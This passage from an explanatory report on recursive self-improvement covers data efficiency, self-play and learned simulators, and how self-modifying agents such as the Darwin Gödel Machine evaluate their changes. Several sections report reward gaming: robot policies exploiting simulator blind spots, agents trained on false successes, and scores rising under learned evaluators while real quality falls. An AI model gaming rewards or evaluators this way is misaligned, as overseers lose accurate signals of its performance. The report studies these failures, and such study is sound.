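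A model also improved by practicing on simulators it had written. This is a clear case of a system supplying its own training data without collapsing, because running the code determines each answer, whatever the model would predict. But Astorga and colleagues describe the result only as "one-step bootstrapping". They did not show that the improved model could write better simulators, learn more from them, and keep repeating the cycle, as recursive self-improvement would require.

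The checker also cannot show that the simulator's rules match the world, because running the code only shows what follows from those rules. When a small model translated a medical scale for judging the severity of strokes into code, step by step, it got the structure right in 52 of 100 attempts, compared with 20 when it wrote everything at once. A wrong simulator's answers are just as exact as a correct one's. This may hardly matter for training general skill at causal reasoning, since invented rules work as well as real ones for that purpose, but a model trained this way on medicine would also learn the simulator's mistakes.

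Coverage is therefore a harder problem than collapse. Chen and colleagues found in their survey that self-training works for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but deteriorates in fields where a computer can't. A system can generate almost unlimited practice in fields with checkable answers, but to learn about cells, markets or materials, it still needs someone or something to observe them.

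### Whether machines will always need so much data

The shortage of text is serious only because language models learn so inefficiently. A child who hears 15,000 words a day (about 100 minutes of speech) hears around 55 million words by the age of ten. The largest training sets of 2024 contained about 8 trillion words, at 0.8 words per token, which is roughly 150,000 times as many. If training sets have kept growing 2.4-fold a year, the ratio is now over 800,000.

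The comparison somewhat favors the child. Nobody expects a ten-year-old to know tax law or write software in a dozen programming languages, and these figures, like Griffiths's word counts, leave out evolution and everything children see and touch. But a ten-year-old speaks fluently and can follow an unfamiliar argument, so a learner can acquire those abilities from a tiny fraction of what a language model is trained on.

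Some of the difference comes from the quality of the text. *It's All Training* cites an experiment in which mixing one part useful text with seven parts junk cut the useful knowledge a model could store by a factor of 20. Better data can recover some of this loss, but it probably can't make up a factor of 100,000, and closing the rest of the gap would take a better way of learning.

There is some evidence from vision that a better method can make a large difference. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network on video from cameras that young children wore. The main version, BabyZWM, used 868 hours from 34 children, or about three months of waking life. A stricter version used only 132 hours from one child, recorded between ages 9 and 30 months. If a toddler is awake for 12 hours a day, that is 11 days of waking life.

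The network receives one frame of video and a random tenth of another frame from a fraction of a second later, and predicts the rest of the later frame. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the visible patches of the second mainly help the network work out what has moved. The network therefore learns about appearance and motion separately. Its training uses no labels such as "cup" or "hand".

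Once the network is trained, the researchers probe it by changing its input slightly and comparing its predictions. To find the edges of a cup, they shift one small patch of it and see what else the network predicts will move, since whatever moves with the patch belongs to the same object. By combining such probes, they test several abilities without further training.

- In tracking how points move between two frames of real video, BabyZWM was competitive with systems trained on labeled examples. It was slightly worse on artificial video, which those systems had trained on.
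- It judged which of two points was farther away with over 90% accuracy, using a pair of images like those from two eyes. This was better than older general-purpose models such as GPT-4o.
- In separating objects from their surroundings, it matched several systems trained on large labeled collections but fell slightly short of SAM 2, which learned from far more human labeling.
- It came close to 100% on most categories of a new test of simple physics, such as what happens to an object when a hand removes its support. V-JEPA2, a rival design, did similarly well with its usual training but not when trained on the children's video.

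The version trained on one child's video did about as well as BabyZWM on most tasks. BabyZWM kept most of the performance of the same network trained on about 7,000 hours of much more varied video. V-JEPA2 did worse than BabyZWM when trained on the same children's video, so the gap between them seems to come from the design of the learner.

Aw and colleagues did not test children on the same tasks. They assumed that people would score near the maximum and used the best specialized systems as a stand-in for human performance, so the results do not show that the network sees as well as a toddler. The physics test covers only a moment at a time and leaves out object permanence, the knowledge that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. People also devised the questions that turn the network's predictions into answers, whereas a child has to work out what to ask. The network does not learn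 language, where data is in short supply.

Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that neural networks must need vastly more experience than children do. The need for data depends on the learning method, and while text was plentiful, companies had little reason to look for methods that use less of it. Villalobos and colleagues expect investment in data efficiency to rise as text becomes scarce. Artificial researchers could do much of that work, since they can test a learning method on a small amount of data and score it automatically. If they found a method that learned language even a hundred times as efficiently as today's models do, the existing stock of text would train a model as well as 30,000 trillion tokens would with current methods.

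## Whether practice in simulated worlds can replace growing up in the real one

Children get much of their experience by acting on the world and seeing what happens, so their experience is not limited by how much people have written. A machine can do the same in a simulated world, where practice is inexpensive and mistakes do no damage. If this worked for every skill, a self-improving system would never run out of experience. Simulated practice worked extremely well in board games, and researchers are now trying it in video games, in worlds that neural networks generate, and in robotics.

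### Self-play in Go and chess

Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned from games against itself in the 1950s. The method became famous in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. AlphaZero soon did the same in chess and in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

AlphaGo Zero contains a network that looks at a position and produces a probability *p* for each legal move and an estimate *v* of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Before moving, the program explores possible continuations, mostly those the network rates highly, and this search gives it better move probabilities, π. When the game ends, the rules determine the true result *z*. Training then changes the network to reduce

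(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large. The first part is large when the network misjudged who would win, and the second when its first impression of the moves differed from what the search found. A better network improves the next search, which in turn gives the network something better to imitate. In three days, AlphaGo Zero played about 4.9 million games this way. At four games a day, a person would need more than 3,300 years.

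Self-play works so well here because a computer can reproduce the rules exactly. A strategy that wins in practice therefore also wins in a tournament. Nobody can dispute who won, and winning is all the program has to do. The opponent also improves as fast as the player, so the games never become too easy or too hard.

Few other activities are like this. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) explain in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that learning by acting is easy when there are few possible actions and the state of the world is easy to track, as in chess. A robot may have 200 to 300 separate ways to move, in a world with virtually unlimited states. Planning does not always require exact rules, though. DeepMind's MuZero learned its own model of Go and used it to look ahead, but it still played its training games under the real rules, which exposed the model's mistakes.

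*RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (2026) distinguishes two easily confused uses of simulators. A Go program solves its simulator, because the simulated game is the real game. A household robot that practices in a simulated kitchen uses the simulator as a substitute for a real one, and any difference between the two kitchens can lead to errors, such as breaking a plate.

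### How SIMA 2 trains itself

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 is an agent that plays 3D video games as a person does, by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. It is built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. Most of the tasks in these games have no official winner. Nothing on the screen confirms, for example, that the player has moved closer to a rain collector. Someone has to choose the tasks and judge the attempts, and the SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, gave both jobs to other Gemini models:

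1. A task setter looks at the current state of the game and gives the agent an instruction that it can probably carry out from there.
2. The agent tries, and the system records a video of the attempt.
3. A reward model watches the video and scores it from 0 to 100. The score depends on whether the agent completed the task and on whether it avoided unnecessary actions, and 50 or more counts as a success.
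4. The agent trains on its own scored attempts, and the process starts again. The task setter can see the scores, so it can give the agent more practice at whatever it does badly.

The SIMA Team tried this in ASKA, a Viking village-building game that the agent had not been trained on. They first used a fixed set of tasks that people had chosen, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. At first, the agent succeeded at fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of practice, it succeeded at all of them and scored higher on average than people who had played ASKA for hours.

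That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the reward model that scored the people had also trained the agent. The agent had practiced avoiding whatever lowers the score, and the people had not. A second test is more convincing. The SIMA Team let the task setter choose the practice, then had people instruct the agent to advance as far as it could in the game. It got much further than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour, which is evidence of progress that doesn't depend on the reward model's score.

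The agent also practiced inside Genie 3, a world model that generates realistic scenes from a description and lets a player move around in them. It trained on tasks in city scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practiced. This means the agent learned something more general than the layout of particular streets. However, the tasks mostly involved finding the way to something, and Genie 3 generated both the practice and test scenes. So the experiment shows that skills carry over between generated worlds, but it does not test whether they carry over to the real one.

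People supplied much of what made this possible. Before practicing alone, SIMA 2 trained mostly on recordings of people playing other games. Without that training, the same type of Gemini model succeeded at only 3.2% of the tasks in those games, and a larger one at 7.0%. People also suggested most of the tasks for an earlier stage of training, and the SIMA Team adjusted the reward model's instructions until its scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos. Gemini itself had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

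The SIMA Team calls the process open-ended, and the tasks do change as the agent improves, but the standard for judging them stays the same. A better agent also doesn't make the Gemini models better at setting and scoring tasks. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a process can keep producing better agents without getting better at producing them. SIMA 2 shows that a system can generate useful experience for itself, which recursive self-improvement requires, but its gains do not yet speed up later gains.

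### A harder test on the Game Boy

*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, September 2026) tested self-improvement with much less human help. Agents had free access to the first game in each of five Game Boy series, including Pokémon and Bomberman, but received no demonstrations, instructions or rewards. They then had to complete short tasks, such as unlocking a door, both in that game and in an unseen game from the same series. People can do all 500 tasks. Without practice, the best model, Gemini-3.6-Flash, completed 49.3%.

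Ashok and colleagues tried three methods of self-improvement on Gemma-4-31B, a smaller Google model that initially completed 40.7% of the tasks.

- **A world model.** A network learned to predict the next screen for every possible button press, so that the agent could choose the most promising one. The predictions were too inaccurate to be useful, and task completion fell by 3.4%.
- **Practice at its own tasks.** The model proposed tasks, attempted them, judged whether it had succeeded, and trained on the attempts it considered successful. Average completion fell to 22.6%. In Pokémon Crystal it fell from 36% to 4%.
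- **Curiosity.** An agent earned a reward for reaching screens unlike any it had seen before. The model then studied the most highly rewarded sequences and wrote itself a guide to the game. The guide raised completion from 72% to 88% in Bomberman Pocket but lowered it by 29% in Deja Vu, a detective adventure. The average rose only to 41.5%.

Practice at self-chosen tasks is nearly the same method that worked for SIMA 2. Ashok and colleagues suspect that it failed here because the model could not detect whether it had completed a task, so it trained on its own mistakes. SIMA 2 was scored by a separate model, using standards that people had adjusted. The SIMA 2 agent also started in ASKA with skills from several similar games. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these two differences mattered more.

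The longer test was to play two fan-made Pokémon games. Gemini-3.6-Flash started well in the official Pokémon Red. It had a plan on the first screen, and within 100 steps it had obtained its first Pokémon, won a battle and reached the next city. In the fan-made Pokémon Brown, a player has to walk south to the next town to get a first Pokémon. The agent wandered between houses in the starting town, got stuck in a loop and never left. Leading models can list nearly all the steps to finish the official games, but less than 30% of those for the fan-made ones. Much of what looked like skill at exploring in the official game was therefore knowledge that people had written down.

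These results do not show that machines cannot learn unfamiliar games. Ashok and colleagues did not test the strongest models, and they tried the three methods on only one model. They also report that models have reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions that Chollet helped to design. They argue that those games are simple and show the player everything at once, whereas a Pokémon player has to remember what is in the next town. That distinction seems fair, but models mastered ARC-AGI-3 quickly, which is a reason to doubt that the Game Boy results will hold for long.

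### Simulators that are wrong in the learner's favor

When SIMA 2 played ASKA, the game's code determined what happened after each action. For most real activities, nobody has written such code. Researchers can instead train a world model on recordings, but the agent also learns the model's mistakes.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes how practice in simulation can go wrong for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The researchers trained simulators on 10,000 rows of recorded walking, and the simulators predicted other recordings accurately. But the training data contained no falls, and the simulators predicted a fall in at most 0.2% of 512 practice episodes. The policies (rules for choosing actions) that had practiced in these simulators fell in all 80 tests outside them.

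Training can produce results like this because it selects for whatever earns a high score, so it tends to find situations in which the simulator wrongly predicts success. In this case, the policies had moved into states far from anything in the recordings. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, the problem is general. People mostly record successful demonstrations, and a model that learns from them tends to predict that actions will succeed.

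The errors can also become more frequent during training. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained language models in a simulator, then replayed the models' actions in an environment that actually ran them. The simulator had reported false successes in 37 of 1,024 attempts after 30 rounds of training, and in 131 after 75 rounds. False failures stayed between 8 and 12.

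A single false success can affect every attempt in its group, because the training method compares attempts at the same task with one another. In simplified form, an attempt with reward *r* is encouraged or discouraged according to

*A* = (*r* − μ) / σ

where μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose that two of eight attempts really succeed. Each success gets an *A* of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If the simulator mistakes one failure for a success, that attempt's *A* changes from −0.58 to 1.29, so the agent learns to repeat it. The real successes also drop to 1.29, so the agent learns less from what it did right.

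A simulator can mislead an agent even when each of its responses is realistic. In *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) studied agents that practice conversation with a language model playing a human user. The simulated user keeps reacting in the same few typical ways, so the agent learns narrow strategies that suit those reactions. It then does badly with other simulators and with real people. The researchers call this simulator collapse. Unlike a model in model collapse, the simulator never changes.

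Suppose 60% of real users want short answers and 40% want long ones, but every simulated user wants short ones. An agent that always answers briefly would satisfy all the simulated users but only 60% of the real ones. An agent that first asks what the user wants might satisfy 90% of each group, yet training in the simulator would favor the agent that never asks. Yu and colleagues studied simulated people, so their result is only indirect evidence about simulated kitchens or forests. But a world model that generated only typical kitchens would probably cause a similar problem.

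### From the simulator to the real world

Engineers can correct a simulator by adding new experience as the agent improves. *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026) compared two simulators in a robotics experiment, one that kept learning during the agent's training and one that stayed fixed. Measured against the true images, the updated simulator's images had roughly half the average squared error of the fixed one's. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a similar result with agents that use websites, which stopped improving when the simulator stayed fixed and improved further when it was retrained alongside them. However, there is little evidence of this kind outside web tasks.

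This solution brings back the problem that simulation was supposed to avoid, because somebody has to collect the new experience. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?*, explain that real practice is a poor main source of training because it is slow and expensive, some mistakes can't be undone, and a laboratory has only so many robots. Even resetting an experiment takes work, since a person or a robot has to pick up the cup and put it back, whereas a computer can restore a simulated table instantly.

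A robot can learn many behaviors from little real experience of its own, though. *Physical AI* describes a humanoid robot whose developers started with recordings of one task, picking up an object and putting it down, in one environment. They used a video model to generate more examples from these recordings, and the robot learned 22 new behaviors, some of which it could perform in places it had never seen. The video model had presumably learned about many other movements from its training videos, so the robot was drawing on far more real-world experience than its own.

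*Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, a survey by Dong, Xia and colleagues published in November 2026, sets out a path from virtual worlds to the real one. An agent would first practice in a simple simulation, then in more and more realistic ones, and finally in the real world. Its real experience would then be used to make the simulation more accurate, and the agent would keep learning in both. Research already covers parts of this path, but the survey found few systems in which the improved agent also improves the process of improvement.

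The survey also found that general-purpose models had become surprisingly good at controlling robots. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 gave robots low-level movement commands without any changes to the models' weights. Their ability to handle objects still lagged behind their other skills, and nobody outside the companies knows whether their training included data from robots. Still, these models learned language, mathematics and programming before they could handle objects, whereas children learn to handle objects first. A machine evidently does not need a childhood in the physical world to think abstractly.

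Some of the feared failures may be rare. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) finds documented cases in which agents lost abilities or saved wrong lessons to memory. But within the amounts of training reported so far, it treats several other dangers as inferred rather than observed, including model collapse and agents that increasingly exploit their reward. Longer training could still reveal them. The survey is more definite that each physical trial still takes just as many resources when an agent sets its own goals and scores its own attempts.

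### How a child's development differs

Dupoux and colleagues give the example of a toddler with a new toy. The child may try things at random, watch another child play, follow a parent's instructions, or stop and think about what else the toy could do. Nobody has to tell the child when to switch. In AI, engineers usually decide this in advance, typically with a long phase of learning from text followed by a phase of learning from rewards.

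In SIMA 2, a task setter chooses the agent's goals, and in some ways it may choose better than a child would. It has access to the score of every past attempt and can give the agent more practice at what it does worst. However, the SIMA Team told the task setter to concentrate on skills that help a player advance in the game, whereas a child who finds the game boring can invent another one.

Curiosity helps children to choose well. Infants pay most attention to things of medium complexity, which gives them a natural curriculum of material they are ready to learn. The curiosity reward in GameBoyWorlds was much cruder, since it depended only on how different a screen looked:

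reward = 1 − similarity to the most similar earlier screen

By this measure, a screen full of random static would remain interesting forever. Agents often learned one route to one unusual screen, so Ashok and colleagues had to restart exploration several times and count everything from earlier rounds as already seen. One better measure is how quickly the learner's predictions are improving. Dupoux and colleagues report that researchers have used rewards of this general kind in video games, but so far only to a limited extent in robotics.

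A child's body supplies goals and feedback that no engineer had to design. A hungry child looks for food, and a child who touches a hot stove learns from the pain to keep away. The body also simplifies early learning. Babies are nearsighted and tend to move groups of muscles together, so they have less to see and fewer movements to choose from. In a simulation, a fall hurts nobody, which is a great advantage for an agent that needs thousands of attempts to learn to walk. But the agent will learn to avoid falling only if the simulator detects falls and someone has made them lower the score.

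Bodily feedback can also mislead. Dupoux and colleagues point out that animals evolved to reproduce, but their everyday behavior follows substitute goals, which sometimes lead to addiction or self-harm. Animals, like machines, can therefore exploit a flawed reward. But an animal that does so too often tends to leave fewer descendants, while an agent in a simulator can continue until an engineer notices.

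Children also have teachers, and they pay attention to which ones are reliable. SIMA 2 can have a teacher at all times, and in some tests a larger Gemini model gave it instructions while it played. But if the same model teaches and grades every copy, every copy learns the same mistakes, whereas a child who hears something false from one adult will probably hear another correct it.

People are also better at learning new things without losing old ones. A child who learns to ride a bicycle does not get worse at arithmetic. After its game training, SIMA 2 scored 15.4% lower than the original Gemini model on competition mathematics, 19.5% lower on difficult science questions and 8.4% lower on programming. The SIMA Team calls these losses modest, but they occurred even though the team had mixed ordinary training material into the game data to prevent them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic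 Systems* (2026) describes such losses as a general risk of training a model for a long time on narrow rewards. Brains replay recent experiences during sleep, which seems to help memories last, and engineers can imitate this by training a model on old material alongside the new. They can also keep the original model, but then they have two specialized models instead of one that can do both jobs.

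People learn quickly as well. To measure how beginners perform in ASKA and Minecraft, the SIMA Team could use only each player's first attempts, because players were no longer beginners after two or three tasks. They completed about 32% of the ASKA tasks and 19% of the Minecraft tasks on those attempts, so the games were not easy. SIMA 2 needed repeated rounds of retraining to master ASKA. People learn much more from each hour of experience than AI does, as they also do from the language they hear as children.

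### One life and many copies

Machines can make up for this with quantity. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent in a simulation at ten times normal speed. Together they accumulate 18 years of experience in about 16 hours, but each copy has lived through less than a week. For learning to grasp a cup, a thousand separate weeks may be better than 18 continuous years, because the copies meet a greater variety of cups. Separate weeks are much less useful for learning to run a five-year project, since no copy ever sees how one turns out. At ten times normal speed, a single copy would need six months to reach the end of one.

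*RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* argues that researchers should not run parallel copies of a simulator when it stands in for the real world. A deployed agent usually has only one world to learn in, so a method that looks fast with a thousand copies may be far too slow for a robot in one kitchen. This is a good rule for testing methods that have to learn after deployment. It matters less if the robot can do most of its learning beforehand and needs only small adjustments in the kitchen.

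For people, evolution did this earlier learning. Dupoux and colleagues propose an artificial version of evolution's outer loop, in which each agent would learn during a simulated life and each life would count as a single data point. They estimate that this would take millions of lives, so the simulation would have to be realistic and run much faster than real time. If one computer could simulate a ten-year childhood in an hour, 1,000 computers could simulate a million childhoods in about six weeks. At normal speed, they would need 10,000 years.

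Dupoux and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that systems able to learn a broad range of things on their own, as animals do, were probably decades away. Their reasons, especially the lack of fast and realistic simulators, are still good. But their forecast is about machines that learn as children do, and a machine might not need to learn that way to improve itself. General-purpose models have also quickly become better at controlling robots since then, through a different approach.

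### What a simulation can teach

A realistic world has to be able to surprise the learner. According to *PAN 2* (2026), which presents a world model for training agents, such a world must keep track of what the agent has done, contain information that the agent does not have, and keep extending as the agent explores, so that a room behind a door is still there after the agent has left it. Infants are surprised when an object seems to do something impossible, because the real world has never behaved that way. An agent that had grown up in a generated world where cups sometimes vanish would have no reason to be surprised by a vanishing cup.

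A simulation can teach things that its makers do not know. The rules of Go are simple, yet AlphaGo Zero found strategies that were new to human players by working out what follows from those rules. But no amount of practice could have revealed that a rule was wrong, just as the robot's policies could not learn about falling from simulators that left it out. Only a comparison with the real world can expose that kind of error, as with the tumor simulators that language models wrote for one another. Copying, speed and harmless mistakes give the machine more practice, but they do not make the simulated world more accurate.

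How much this slows a self-improving system depends on what the system is trying to improve. Much AI research already takes place inside computers, so the system can do it without a body or a childhood. When it tests a new training method on a small model, it is running a real experiment, because the model and its score are real, though the result may not hold for a much larger model.

Developing robots, medicines and materials also requires experiments in the real world. An agent can practice surgery a million times on simulated patients, but it learns how real patients react only as quickly as they recover. Simulated practice might therefore speed up progress only in narrow areas, while knowledge of the physical world still grows at the speed of physical experiments. Artificial researchers could help by improving the simulators, but they would need real-world measurements to find where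 the simulators were wrong.

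## Whether a system can tell that a change has made it better

Artificial researchers with enough chips, data and practice could still make their successors worse. A proposed change may help, do nothing or do harm, and a system that can't tell which will not improve, however fast it works. Every improvement loop therefore needs an evaluator. SIMA 2's evaluator was a reward model that people had adjusted, whereas the Game Boy agents that judged their own attempts ended up training on their mistakes. In their survey, Chen and colleagues treat each loop as a bet that some signal can substitute for human judgment, and argue that this signal limits how good the loop can get.

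### From proof checkers to self-assessment

The survey ranks evaluators by how reliable they are:

1. **Proof checkers and other formal verifiers** accept only what follows from the rules. A loop can run indefinitely without accepting a false result, but people first have to state the goal formally.
2. **Tests, compilers and benchmarks** run the work and see what happens. They are reliable but incomplete, since a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried.
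3. **Learned judges** are models that grade other models' work. They agree with people about 80% of the time, but they tend to prefer long answers and their own answers.
4. **Self-assessment** relies on signals such as a model's confidence in its answer. It costs almost nothing and is the easiest to fool.

Evaluators lower on the list are less reliable but cover more tasks, because a model can assess itself on anything while it can prove very little. The most impressive cases of self-improvement, such as AlphaEvolve, use evaluators from the top two levels. Chen and colleagues call this a pattern in the literature, not a measured law.

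An evaluator that is usually right can still fail once a system starts optimizing for its scores. In research that the survey cites, models trained to score well with a learned evaluator improved at first, then got worse with further training even as their scores kept rising. A model that grades its own answers also tends to reward the mistakes it is most confident about. In another experiment, models from three companies criticized and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside information. The amount that changed in each revision fell by 55%, so the models were mostly rewording what they had. A single outside check in the third round was enough to make them revise substantively again.

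### When most changes do not help

Even a fairly good test can fail if few of the proposed changes are any good. Suppose that a system proposes 1,000 changes to itself and that 10% of them would help. Its test passes 80% of the good changes and 10% of the rest. It then accepts 80 of the 100 good changes and 90 of the other 900, so the share of accepted changes that are real gains is

80 / (80 + 90) ≈ 47%

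If only 1% of the changes would help, the same test accepts 8 good ones and 99 others, and the share of accepted changes that help falls to about 7%. To get back to 47%, the test would have to pass fewer than 1% of the changes that don't help. As a system improves itself and the easy ideas run out, good changes probably become rarer, so a test that works well early on could become nearly useless later even if the test itself stays the same.

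A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. When 10% of the changes are good, requiring changes to pass both tests raises the share of accepted changes that are real gains from 47% to 88%. Asking the same questions again helps much less, because a change that happens to suit those questions will probably pass again.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, measured how often self-improving agents mistake a change for an improvement. Their agents rewrote their own scaffolds to get better at answering questions and writing programs. When the agents accepted any change that raised the score on a validation set, 45.59% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. A stricter statistical rule cut this to 2.78% and led to the largest final gain of the methods compared, an average of 24.84 percentage points.

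In simplified form, the stricter rule works like a series of bets. The system starts with a stake of 1 and, on each test task, bets part of it that the new version will beat the old one. If the new version is no better, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A system that accepts a change only when the stake reaches 20 will therefore accept a useless change at most 5% of the time.

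Over hundreds of changes, even a 5% risk adds up. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, deal with this by making each test stricter than the one before. If δ is the total risk that the system may take, one suitable limit for test number *k* is

αₖ = δ / (*k*(*k* + 1))

With a δ of 5%, the limits are 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on. They never add up to more than 5%, so the chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't help stays below 5%. In a simulation without such a rule, a program adjusted its own settings for 40 rounds, and a quick screening test let through at least one change that didn't help in 76.5% of the runs.

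The price of this certainty is more testing. If a change raises the average score by μ, one of the tests that Wu and colleagues describe is sure to be large enough when the number of test tasks is above

(2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

where α is the risk of accepting a useless change and β the risk of missing a good one. With an α of 2.5% and a β of 20%, about 2,000 tasks are enough to confirm a gain of ten percentage points, but a gain of one point takes about 200,000. Other tests may need fewer. Still, a system whose improvements are getting smaller will have to spend more and more of its computing power on finding out whether they are real.

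### The Gödel machine and its successors

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that must meet a very strict standard, mathematical proof, before it changes its own code. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its code, what it knows about its environment and the rewards it should collect. It may rewrite any of its software, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that switching now will bring more expected reward than keeping the current code. Because the machine could keep its current code and find a better rewrite later, the proof must also show that switching now is better than waiting.

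Such proofs are hard to find. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. Even a tool that sounds useful may suit one setup and confuse an agent in another, and in practice nobody can prove in advance which will happen. Schmidhuber argued that if there is no proof that a change would help, people cannot do much either, but people often adopt useful changes without proof, by trying them.

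The Darwin Gödel Machine also tries out its changes. It can rewrite its tools and working methods, but not its language model or the rules for choosing which version to modify next. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that can also rewrite the procedure it uses to propose changes.

| System | Task | Initial score | Best version's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Fixing problems in real software (SWE-bench) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
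| Darwin Gödel Machine | Programming in several languages (Polyglot) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Hyperagents | Polyglot | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| Hyperagents | Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 0% | 71.0% |
| Hyperagents | Designing rewards to train a simulated robot | 0.060 | 0.372 |

Over 80 rounds, the Darwin Gödel Machine gave itself more precise tools for viewing and editing files, and began to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best. These changes also helped a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose score on SWE-bench rose from 19% to 59.5%. The version that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as the version that evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot version improved less on SWE-bench, from 20% to 24.5%. So the changes did more than exploit a single test, although both benchmarks consist of programming tasks.

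The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps weaker versions in its archive and sometimes builds on them. The line of versions that led to its best SWE-bench agent included two that scored lower than their parents, and a rule of accepting only improvements would have ended that line. A change's immediate effect on the score therefore doesn't fully show whether the change was worth making. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, tries to account for this by judging a version by its whole line of descendants.

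The Darwin Gödel Machine can get better at improving itself because it practices programming, and modifying its own code is a programming task. An agent that practiced writing poetry would not get this benefit. Hyperagents is meant to work for other tasks too. Its rise from 0% to 71% on the conference papers overstates its improvement, because the initial version scored 0% only by not giving its answers in the required format. A reviewer program designed by people scored 63%.

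Zhang and colleagues tested whether skill at improving carries over to a new field. They took versions of the system that had evolved on tasks involving conference papers and robots, and gave them 50 rounds to produce an agent that could grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The resulting agents' accuracy rose from 0% to 63%, while agents from an adapted Darwin Gödel Machine stayed at 0%. Nearly all of the benefit came from the procedure for proposing changes, which had acquired useful features such as score tracking and note-taking. The system wrote in one note that its latest version accepted 94% of papers and that an earlier correction had gone too far.

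The transfer mainly saved time. After 200 rounds, versions that started with the transferred procedure reached 64% and versions that started from scratch reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Hyperagents also kept the language model, tasks and scoring method fixed. It is a sophisticated case of bounded self-refinement, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that its progress sustains itself.

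Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that an agent's gains must shrink as long as the set of changes it can reach stays the same. Rewriting the scaffold could enlarge that set. For example, an agent might improve its own evaluator by writing a tool to check program fixes that it could not check before. They expect the fixed model to eventually limit how far the agent can improve, but they have not tested either idea.

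### Why no automatic gate can be perfect

A proof requirement rejects many good changes, and a test lets some bad ones through. One might hope for a method that avoids both errors. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no fully general one exists. They call the program that decides whether to accept a change the gate. The proof goes like this:

1. Suppose there is a gate that always gives an answer, accepts only real improvements and never rejects one.
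2. Let the score be very simple. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a certain input, and otherwise 0. The current program outputs 0, so it scores 0.
3. Write a new program that runs the gate on itself and then does the opposite of what the verdict would justify. If the gate accepts it, it outputs 0. If the gate rejects it, it outputs 1.
4. If the gate accepts the new program, the program scores 0 and is no improvement. If the gate rejects it, the program scores 1 and was an improvement. The gate is wrong in both cases, so it cannot be the perfect gate of step 1.

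Step 3 requires a program that can refer to its own code, and a standard theorem of computer science guarantees that such a program exists. A computer has checked the proof. The result also covers a task that seems easier, where the gate only has to find one improvement in a list that contains some.

Adding randomness does not help. If a gate flips coins and is wrong at most a third of the time, an ordinary program could check every possible sequence of flips and choose the more likely verdict. That program would be a perfect gate, which cannot exist. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to write a program that the gate misjudges, but such a program still exists. A system can also learn to predict a hidden gate from its past decisions.

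The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible program. It does not show that self-improvement is impossible, because a system can make a lot of progress with a gate that is sometimes wrong. The theorem also does not cover gates that consult a person, but people would face the same limit if a program could predict their verdicts, since it could then do the opposite of whatever they decided.

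Such a gate becomes possible if the number of candidates, the number of tasks and the running time are all limited. Suppose the gate tests at most 100 candidates and gives each one a minute per task. It can run them all and accept one that scores higher than the current program. The trick in step 3 no longer works, because a candidate would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes longer than a minute.

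The drawback is that the guarantee now applies only to the score under the time limit. Moser and colleagues show how far this score can be from the true one. Suppose a program solves all of ten tasks, but too slowly to count. Its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. An update makes it solve one task quickly but fail another completely, so the measured score rises to 1 and the true score falls to 9. After five such updates, both scores are 5. The gate correctly accepted each update because the measured score rose, but the program has lost half of its ability. Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional check with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

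### Why the test has to stay out of reach

Some changes make a system's own test results less trustworthy. Suppose a system learns to separate two kinds of points on a line using a polynomial. A polynomial of degree *d* can fit any labels on *d* + 1 points, even random ones. If the system raises the degree whenever this improves the fit, it can eventually fit any labels, so a good fit is no longer evidence that it will do well on new points.

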